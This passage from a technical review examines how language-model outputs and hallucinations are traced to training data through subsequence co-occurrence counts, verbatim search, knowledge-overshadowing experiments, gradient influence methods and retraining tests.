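| **Average** | **19.8** | **46.5** | **27.5** | **42.5** |

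The search did better in every domain. (ReAgent is missing for Llama-70B because it could not finish within ten days of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip.)

However, the search optimises nearly the same quantity that this test measures. It picks the subsequence with the highest reproducibility rate across 512 variants of the prompt, and the test measures that rate across differently generated prompts. The other methods are designed to find the tokens that matter most for the prediction in the original prompt. So the result shows that the search generalises to new prompts, but not that the other methods fail to find those tokens. A closer comparison would use a simpler search with the same 512 answers and the same goal.

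The rates also depend heavily on how the blanks are filled, so no single rate measures how strongly a subsequence triggers an error in ordinary use. For biographies, the search's rate on Llama-70B was 48.0 percent when BERT filled them in and 7.6 percent when ChatGPT wrote the sentences.

Some matches don't repeat the original error. In one example, Llama-70B wrongly included Neptune among the planets whose names contain the letter L. A later prompt, filled with random tokens, led it to list planets whose names contain a T, and it included Neptune again. That answer is correct, but it still counts as a match. An output that would appear in most lists of planets can have a high reproducibility rate even with a weak trigger, which may partly explain why even the baselines reach 58 and 64 percent on counting questions. The association score would correct for this by dividing by the output's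 overall probability, but the reproducibility rate does not.

The prime-number example has a similar problem. When asked whether 10463 is prime, the model said no and gave the factorisation 103 × 101. But 10463 is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10403. Any product containing 103 or 101 counted as a match, so "103 × 119527" qualified when a new prompt contained the number 12310463. The model does seem to repeat its habit of using 103 as a factor, although it no longer gives the same false answer.

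Sun and colleagues also tested shorter subsequences. When they kept only a quarter of the tokens and replaced the rest with random ones, both models still reproduced more than 20 percent of the errors, which they take as evidence of strong dependence on subsequences. But they replaced tokens only in the user's question, not in the system prompt. In the prime-number example, the system prompt instructs the model to answer yes or no and to give a factorisation if the answer is no, which already makes a product likely. Testing questions with none of the original tokens would show how much of the 20 percent comes from these instructions.

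### Counting in Dolma

The second step requires a model with public training data. Sun and colleagues used Olmo-7B-Instruct, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is openly available. They describe it as about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For each trigger $q$ and wrong output $o$ from the HALoGEN experiment, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{number of documents that contain }q\text{ and then }o}{\text{number of documents that contain }q}$$

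and compared it with the reproducibility rate. The two had an overall correlation of 0.72, so a linear relationship with the corpus frequency would account for about half of the variation in the rates. Sun and colleagues conclude that subsequence associations are an effective way to trace hallucinations back to the training corpus.

The count requires the tokens to occur in the right order, but they can be anywhere in the document. If "coffee at" occurs in the first paragraph and "night" 3,000 tokens later, the document counts as a match for (coffee, at) and "night". The probability gap in the decomposition is much more specific because it concerns only the next token.

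Many matches in such long documents arise by chance. Suppose a trigger consists of three different tokens, each making up one in a thousand tokens of text. If tokens occurred independently, about 78 percent of documents would contain the trigger as a subsequence, but only about four in a million would contain the three tokens side by side. In about 75 percent of the documents with the trigger, an equally common output token would follow it somewhere, even with no association between the two. An output token that makes up one in a million tokens would follow in fewer than 1 percent.

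This matters for the correlation because a model also produces common outputs more often than rare ones. For example, three outputs might appear in 1, 30 and 60 percent of answers regardless of the prompt, and in the same percentages of documents regardless of their other content. The two sets of percentages would correlate perfectly, although every association score would be zero. One could remove this effect by also computing the association score in the corpus and comparing it with the model's.

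A correlation is also a poor measure of the gap between the model's rates and the corpus frequencies. If the rates were exactly half the frequencies, the correlation would still be 1. Average rates in the seven domains range from 17.3 to 75.5 percent on Olmo-7B, so an overall correlation can partly reflect differences between kinds of question rather than between triggers.

Sun and colleagues present the check as support for their gradient analysis, but they did not measure a gradient or retrain a model. A correlation of 0.72 is consistent with the model having learned its wrong answers from these co-occurrences, but also with it having learned them from related text with different words, or simply preferring common outputs. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the documents with a particular trigger and output, retraining the model, and comparing the result with that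 of removing equally many other documents.

### Pairs of n-grams in the Pile

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* that co-occurrence counts work much better for some tasks than for others. They used the Pythia models and their training corpus, the Pile. They paired an n-gram from a question with one from its correct answer, and kept the pair if the two had similar meanings according to an embedding model. They then divided the number of documents containing both n-grams by the number of occurrences of the first. This is close to the ratio used for Dolma, but the tokens within each n-gram have to be adjacent.

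Wang and colleagues compared this ratio with the probability the model gave the answer's n-gram. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the rank correlation was above 0.35 for n-grams of three tokens and below 0.25 for n-grams of five. It was also above 0.25 for questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that mainly require recalling facts. They found no significant correlation for translation or school-level maths problems.

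These correlations are lower than the 0.72 for Dolma, but the figures can't be compared fairly because the two teams used different kinds of correlation and measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured correct answers on standard tests, while Sun and colleagues measured errors that they had selected for recurring often, with triggers selected for reproducing them. The difference between tasks still appears in both studies. Corpus counts seem most useful for tracing wrong answers to factual questions, and a method that works for a singer's name may not work for an arithmetic error.

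Performance and probabilities have to be treated separately because relevant training text can improve a skill, such as translation, without determining the particular answer. In models with more than 410 million parameters, translations were generally better for languages with more matching n-gram pairs in the Pile. But the number of matching pairs did not predict which phrases a model would favour, and larger models produced more pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

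Changing the prompt gives some further evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for TriviaQA so that their n-grams were either as common or as rare as possible in the training corpus. OLMo-7B answered 36.4 percent of the questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8 percent with the rare wording. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 28.7 and 23.2 percent. But the difference was only 0.3 points for an instruction-tuned Pythia model, and the two wordings may also have differed in clarity. None of this evidence comes from changing the training data, so the team also used gradients to estimate how much individual documents influenced the answers.

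### Verbatim matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, so a reader can see the documents they appear in. For the largest model it supports, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including data used after pretraining. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

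OLMoTrace is fast because it searches a presorted list of every suffix in the corpus, where a suffix is the text from some position onwards. Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other in the list, so a single lookup finds the longest match starting at a given point in the answer. OLMoTrace keeps the matches made up of the least common tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how much vocabulary they share with the prompt and the answer.

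In the coffee example, OLMoTrace could find the phrase "coffee at night" if the model wrote all of it, but if "coffee" occurs only in the prompt and "night" only in the answer, there is no phrase to look up. In the Adam example, it could find documents containing the Adam paper's title, but not the association between that title and the link in the prompt. The advantage of a long verbatim match is that it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas a few common tokens with gaps between them match most long documents.

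Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance to the conversation on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50. These ratings measure relevance to the topic, and the developers warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer. The same warning applies to the Dolma counts, which are even less direct evidence because they don't require the words to be close together.

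Small changes in wording can make a verbatim search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with some names changed. For snippets of seven tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source higher than the paper's own method did. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than that method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name splits a long match into short pieces that many files share. Subsequences with gaps would still match the source because they can skip the changed names, but they would also match many more unrelated files.

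### Changing the training data

Experiments that control the training data provide the strongest evidence that frequent associations cause wrong answers. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a question dominates another in a model's answer. They found that this happens even if every statement in the training data is true. In an example from their later work, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

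Zhang, Li and colleagues (*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, 2025) tested the cause by training models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Each statement belonged to a common group or a rare one. The two groups shared most of their tokens, and the few that differed determined the right answer. In the ten-task example, (singer, El) is the shared part, "Latin" is the rare group's distinguishing token, and "ton" is the common answer.

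They varied the ratio between the groups from 2:1 to 100:1 and measured how often the model gave the common answer to a rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer to a common prompt. This relative rate $R$ grew with the logarithm of the ratio $P$:

$$R=\alpha\,\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. According to this formula, going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises the rate by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. (It can't hold for ever larger ratios, since the rate of wrong answers can't exceed 100 percent.)

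More frequent competing statements made the models more likely to give the wrong answer. Only the ratio changed within this series, so the experiment supports a causal conclusion that the Dolma correlation can't. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models on invented facts. Based on a comparison with Dolma, they also report that more frequent knowledge tends to overshadow less frequent knowledge in Olmo, but they could not control every way of expressing a fact in natural text.

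The errors also became more common as the shared part of the prompt got longer, as would be expected if the models rely mostly on short subsequences. A seven-word prompt with one distinguishing word has 28 subsequences of one or two words, and 7 of them, or 25 percent, include the distinguishing word. In a 50-word prompt, only 4 percent do. Among subsequences of every length, about half include the distinguishing word in either prompt, so if all lengths mattered equally, adding shared words would not make that word less prominent.

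The effect of model size is harder to explain by limited capacity. Among models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones gave the common answer to rare prompts more often, even though they had more room to store the rare associations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more strongly and so generalise too readily from the common group. However, the comparison combined several model families, so the models differed in more than size.

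The experiments use competing subsequences chosen in advance, so they don't test whether a search like Sun and colleagues' would find them in an ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues do have a method for detecting overshadowed tokens. It masks parts of the prompt to find tokens whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions, then adjusts the predictions to give those tokens more weight. This improved factual accuracy by 27.9 percent on their own test of overshadowing, and by 13.1 and 18.3 percent on two existing benchmarks. The method detects tokens that have too little influence on the predictions, such as "singer" in the question about North Korea, while the tracing algorithm would look for the tokens that lead the model to answer "Kim Jong Un".

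## Can shared subsequences explain which training examples influence an output?

Gradients can be used to estimate how each document in Dolma affected the model's answer, whereas counting documents can't show whether any of them changed it. A training example's influence on a test example is its estimated effect on the test example's loss. The decomposition implies that this influence depends on the subsequences the two examples share.

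### The inner product of two gradients

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on a training example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$. To first order, this changes the loss on a test example $z'$ by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$. So if the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ reduces the loss on $z'$. A method called TracIn adds up these inner products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training:

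$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla\ell(\theta_k;z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_k;z')$$

Training examples with positive scores are proponents of the test example, and those with negative scores are opponents.

In a linear layer, each of the two gradients is a sum of outer products, one per position, of an error vector $\delta$ and an input vector $x$. The inner product of two outer products is the product of two ordinary inner products, so

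$$\nabla_W\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_W\ell(z')=\sum_i\sum_j\big(\delta_i\cdot\delta'_j\big)\big(x_i\cdot x'_j\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the positions in the training text and $j$ over those in the test text. This is exact. A pair of positions contributes much only if both the inputs and the errors are similar.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same outer products to study models that apply one block of layers several times. It splits TracIn exactly into one score for each repetition. The total can be near zero because a helpful effect in the early repetitions cancels a harmful one in the late repetitions. Contributions from different positions or subsequences can cancel in the same way.

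### A weighted count of shared subsequences

To get from positions to subsequences, take the output-value matrix of the last attention layer and one prediction from each text. The model predicts from context $s$ in the training text and from $s'$ in the test text. If the features are sums of subsequence embeddings and all the embeddings are close to orthogonal unit vectors, then

$$\nabla_{W_{OV}}\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_{W_{OV}}\ell(z')\;\approx\;\underbrace{\sum_y e(s,y)\,e(s',y)}_{\text{error overlap}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sum_{q}a_q(s)\,a_q(s')}_{\text{shared subsequences}}$$

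The error overlap is positive if the model makes similar mistakes in both contexts and negative if it makes opposite ones. The second factor counts the shared subsequences, each weighted by how strongly it is present in both contexts. For example, "She never drinks coffee at" and "He drinks coffee at" share the words "drinks coffee at", which have seven non-empty subsequences. If the chosen set includes all seven with weight 1, the second factor is 7.

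This factor is a form of the string subsequence kernel, an older measure of similarity between texts. The usual kernel gives a shared subsequence less weight if its tokens are spread over a longer stretch of text. With that rule, the total can be computed without listing every subsequence. The weights a transformer gives subsequences come from attention and follow no such simple rule.

Each prediction in a training document adds its own product of the two factors to the document's influence. The influence is therefore an exact sum over predicted tokens, and its terms show which words of the document would have taught the model something relevant to the test prompt.

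### When sharing a subsequence does harm

In the ten-task example with "singer El" and "Latin singer El", suppose the model gives "ton" a probability of 0.8 in every context. The test prompt is "Latin singer El" and the right answer is "vis". The model's errors on this prompt are +0.8 for "ton" and −0.8 for "vis".

The two Latin training pairs have the same errors as the test prompt, so each has an overlap with it of 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The eight plain pairs have errors of −0.2 for "ton" and +0.2 for "vis", so each has an overlap of −0.16 − 0.16 = −0.32.

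| Training pair | Number of pairs | Error overlap | Shared subsequences | Influence of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin singer El → vis | 2 | +1.28 | 2 | +2.56 |
| singer El → ton | 8 | −0.32 | 1 | −0.32 |

Each plain pair shares (singer, El) with the test prompt, and training on that pair makes the prompt's right answer less likely. A shared subsequence means that the training example affects the prompt, but whether the effect is good or bad depends on the errors.

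The ten influences add up to +2.56, so a step of size 1 on the average loss should reduce the loss on the Latin prompt by about 0.256. The actual reduction is 0.247. At the start of training, when both answers have a probability of 0.5, each Latin pair has an influence of +1 and each plain pair −0.5, for a total of −2. This negative total is why the first step increased the loss on the Latin prompt. Because an influence score applies to a particular stage of training, TracIn has to combine scores from several stages.

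Splitting the scores by subsequence recovers the earlier coefficients. At the 0.8 stage, the terms for (singer, El) again sum to zero over the training set. The examples containing this subsequence can still influence the output, since removing the plain pairs would leave nothing to cancel the terms from the Latin ones.

Influence functions, a method from classical statistics, put the inverse of the Hessian between the two gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters in each direction. The corrected inner product estimates what would happen if an example had slightly more weight and the model then reached a new minimum, whereas TracIn estimates the effects of individual steps. In the ten-task example, the correction reduces the influence of a plain pair on the Latin prompt to zero, because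 the weight for (Latin, El) can offset any change in the weight for (singer, El). The Hessian of a large model is too big to invert exactly, so researchers use approximations.

### Many small inner products

The formula for shared subsequences ignores the inner products between different embeddings. Each of these is small, but there can be a great many.

Suppose two contexts of 20 tokens share one pair of tokens, and the chosen set includes every two-token subsequence, so each context has 190 of them. The shared pair contributes 1 to the second factor, but the other 36,099 combinations are of different pairs, and each adds a small error. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.016, positive or negative. If these errors are independent, their sum is typically about 3 in either direction, three times the shared pair's contribution.

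Errors that all have the same sign are much worse. If every inner product were +0.01, the embeddings would be even closer to orthogonal, but the errors would add up to 361. The formula can therefore be inaccurate even when every pair of embeddings is nearly orthogonal.

If only ten subsequences are strongly present in each context, the typical error falls to about 0.16, and the shared one stands out. However, an analyst usually wants the highest scores in a whole corpus. With normally distributed errors, about one in a billion unrelated contexts would reach 0.93 by chance, almost as much as a context with a real match. (The error overlap helps here, since unrelated contexts usually lead to different next tokens. It helps less for a very common next token like "the".)

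Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that TRAK, a gradient method, was much worse at finding sentences that state a given fact when there were more candidates. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if a correct sentence always came first, was 0.401 with about 300 distracting sentences per fact and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates. They attribute this mainly to the quantity TRAK differentiates and its failure to normalise the gradients, so accumulated small errors are at most part of the explanation.

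### Influence by word

Influence computed from the gradient of a language model's input embedding table splits into one term per shared word, without any assumption about features. The table has a separate row for each word, and a text's gradient is zero in the rows of words it doesn't contain. The inner product of two texts' gradients for this table is therefore a sum over the words that occur in both. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) uses this to build a version of TracIn that gives each shared word its own score.

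In one of their examples, a training comment with the label "non-toxic" tells someone they are "too lazy to fix tags" and ends with a call to "end it". Two toxic test comments contain both "lazy" and "end". The first also calls someone "too lazy", and the training comment's influence on it is −9.2, of which "lazy" contributes −7.6. The second mentions "the lazy days of summer" and urges the reader to end their life. The influence on this comment is −3.45, with −3.12 from "end" and only −0.25 from "lazy". (The formula in the paper has a minus sign that would reverse these scores, but the examples follow the convention used here.)

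Both test comments share the same two words with the training comment, but their scores are very different. The scores can differ because the error signal for a word passes back through the whole network, so it depends on the surrounding text. Longer subsequences could explain the result for "lazy", since the first test comment also contains (too, lazy, to) and the second doesn't. They are a less obvious explanation for "end", because the training comment continues with "kill" and the test comment with "life". Here the model seems to respond to related meanings rather than shared tokens.

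Yeh and colleagues also wrote four pairs of sentences containing "not" for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The gradients for "not" had an inner product of 0.34 between two examples with the same label where it negates "like". The value was negative (−0.12) when the labels differed, as the error overlap predicts, and −0.05 when "not" was part of "not only". The small value for "not only" again shows that a shared word needs a similar context to have much influence.

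### Word order

A subsequence keeps its tokens in order, so the formula predicts that order matters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence fell to almost zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

For example, suppose the test prompt is "coffee prevents" and the answer is "sleep". In the training text "coffee prevents sleep", the model has to predict the same answer after the same subsequence, so both factors are large. The text "sleep suffers after coffee" also contains "coffee" and "sleep", but "sleep" is its first token, which the model never has to predict. The last token the model has to predict is "coffee", and the context before it, "sleep suffers after", shares nothing with the test prompt. No prediction in this text has both a shared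 subsequence and a similar error.

This asymmetry is consistent with the decomposition, but a model based on adjacent words would also show it, because it too predicts from left to right. The measurements also don't directly test the formula for the output-value matrix. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) describes the measurements as influence through the feed-forward layers.

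The 2023 work also found that patterns of influence become more abstract in larger models. If so, a count of shared tokens should explain less of the influence as models grow.

### Comparison with word search

If shared wording determined influence, an ordinary search engine could find the most influential documents. Chang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard search method that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight and ignoring word order.

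They used 5,415 facts, in prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each fact, they checked whether the top documents stated it. They also ran what they call a tail-patch test, in which they trained the finished model for a single step on one retrieved document and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten documents.

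BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer. Many of TrackStar's top documents didn't contain the fact. Some reinforced the typical answers to a type of question, while others contained common names or entities. The passages that state the fact and those that raise the probability of the answer overlapped more in larger models and after more training. This is compatible with the growing abstraction found in 2023, because a passage can state a fact in very different words.

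TrackStar also needed corrections that a plain count of shared subsequences lacks. Without them, the top documents largely matched the wording of the question template. The six words "is located in the following country" have 63 non-empty subsequences, while the two words "Carleton College" have only three. A plain count would therefore score a document with the template and the wrong college far higher than one with just the college's name. Chang and colleagues reduced the weight of roughly 1,000 gradient components, out of about 65,000, that were common across the questions. BM25 gives common words less weight for a similar reason.

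They also divided each gradient by its length so that examples with unusually large gradients didn't dominate. In the ten-task example, this would give each Latin pair a score of +1 and each plain pair −0.71. The harmful plain pairs then look almost as important as the helpful Latin pairs, although their original influence was only an eighth as large.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) obtained a different ranking in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They take a sentence the model has generated and train one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely. They then measure how differently the two copies predict each training example. To first order, this gives the same result as measuring influence in the usual direction, because the inner product of two gradients doesn't depend on their order. The method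 doesn't need a separate gradient for every training example, which saves a great deal of computation.

The table shows the percentage change in the likelihood of the generated text after one training step on the top 1 or top 20 examples. Gecko is a search method that compares texts by their embeddings.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literary texts, top 1 | Literary texts, top 20 |
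|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| Bidirectional | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, word search did far better than TrackStar, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found for influence. Unlike Chang and colleagues, Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models, left out TrackStar's correction for common question wording, and tested whole sentences. They also counted changes in either direction, so an example that makes the text less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. Shared words seem to be a good guide to influence for small models and factual text, but a much poorer one for literary style.

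Neither team included a ranking by shared subsequences, so these comparisons can't show whether gaps and word order would improve on BM25.

### What a finished model can show

A tail-patch test measures how much a finished model would learn from seeing an example again. This amount shrinks as the model learns, as does a subsequence's contribution to the gradient. If the model in the ten-task example gives "ton" a probability of only 0.01 after "Latin singer El", the influence of each Latin pair is 0.0004, compared with 2.56 earlier, even though the model learned the answer from these pairs.

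In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that methods with access only to the final model should be understood as measuring how sensitive that model is to its training examples, and should be judged against further training, with suitable adjustments and averaging. They show that the existing gradient methods all approximate this standard in different ways. Plain gradient methods were sometimes accurate, but less so as the amount of further training grew. Influence functions were more stable, though surprisingly less accurate.

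A full record of training can account for a model's final predictions exactly. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's output as its initial output plus contributions from every training example, parameter and training step, with a separate term for weight decay. The formula covers the AdamW optimiser. Evaluating it requires following the gradient along the path between consecutive training steps. With 100 points along each path, the formula reproduced every prediction of a small transformer trained on modular addition, but with ten points it reproduced only 74.8 percent.

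Even an exact account of how much each training example contributed to an output doesn't determine what the output would have been without one of those examples. Removing an example would change all the later training steps, and with them the contributions of the other examples.

### Removing data and retraining

Removing examples and training a new model is a stronger test because it includes all these later changes. It also shows whether the model can learn the same thing from other examples. In the ten-task example, removing one Latin pair makes little difference after long training, because the model can learn the same answer from the other pair. Removing both leaves no evidence in the data that "vis" is ever correct, so the effect is much larger than the sum of the two individual effects. It therefore makes sense to remove examples in groups.

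Yeh and colleagues did this for three classification tasks. On toxic comments, they fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 examples and selected 40 test comments. For each comment, they removed the top 10, 20 and so on to 100 proponents, and retrained the model ten times for each number because training has a random element. The table gives the average change in the model's output for the correct class. A larger drop means the method found more important examples.

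| Task | Gradients of the last layer | Word overlap × error overlap | Gradients of word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.099 |
| News topics | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.174 |
| Sentence inference | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |

The middle column is the closest available test of the shared-subsequence formula. Its score multiplies the error overlap by the similarity of the two texts' vocabulary, so it has the same form as the formula but uses single words instead of subsequences. It beat the last-layer gradients on toxic comments and news topics but was almost useless for sentence inference, where, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a single negation can change the answer. Subsequences such as (not, like) might capture some of this effect, but the experiment didn't include them.

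In a further experiment, Yeh and colleagues restricted the candidates to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with each test comment. When they trained the word embeddings as usual, removing examples chosen by any of the methods didn't change the predictions. This is fairly direct evidence that shared words matter, at least for toxic comments. With fixed embeddings, removing the top proponents lowered the output by 0.018, but only if the score included common tokens such as the markers at the start and end of every text. These markers let the method compare texts with no significant words in common.

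Yeh and colleagues attribute the last layer's poor results to cancellation. To measure it, they divide the total size of the individual gradients for a group of parameters by the actual change in those parameters. In the ten-task example at the 0.8 stage, this ratio is infinite for the parameters of (singer, El), whose gradients cancel, and 1 for those of (Latin, El). They recommend avoiding parameters with high ratios.

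Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute this in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, proving that parameters with high cancellation can make it easier to distinguish good training examples from bad ones. The ten-task example illustrates this, since the influence of a Latin pair exceeds that of a plain pair by 2.88 with both subsequences but by only 1.28 without (singer, El).

They also added wrong labels to eight language datasets, removed the 30 percent of examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained the models. The correlation between cancellation and accuracy after retraining ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 across models and layers. In larger models, scores from early and middle attention layers often worked better than scores from word embeddings. Within those layers, the largest share of mislabelled examples was found using a small trainable matrix attached to the value matrix. This result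 is encouraging for an analysis of the output-value matrix, but it doesn't show that subsequences were responsible.

The results for Llama-3.2 1B show why such experiments need a control. No influence method improved accuracy more than removing examples at random, even though some methods removed many mislabeled examples.

Berdoz and colleagues checked their method by retraining a small model on literary texts without the 20, 50 or 100 examples it ranked highest, up to 0.6 percent of the data. The loss on the generated sentences rose more than when BM25, Gecko or TrackStar chose the examples to remove. This supports the ranking in the tail-patch test, but the check used only four sentences.

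Chen and colleagues studied influence on a part of the model instead of an answer. They calculated how much each training sample contributed to the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated patterns, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models, ignoring or duplicating up to 10 percent of the samples in the period when these heads form. Ignoring the most influential samples delayed the heads or weakened them, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating randomly chosen samples had no such effect.

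Shared subsequences are a poor explanation for these results. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. These samples share the pattern of repetition, whatever tokens are repeated. A string of meaningless characters can thus help a model learn to complete a repeated name that it has never seen. The string and the text containing the name would have no subsequence in common, so under the formula neither would influence the other.

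The influential samples mostly affected how fast the heads formed. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores, and induction heads still began to form when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95 percent of the samples. Retraining can therefore confirm that a training example has a large influence on something the model would have learned anyway.
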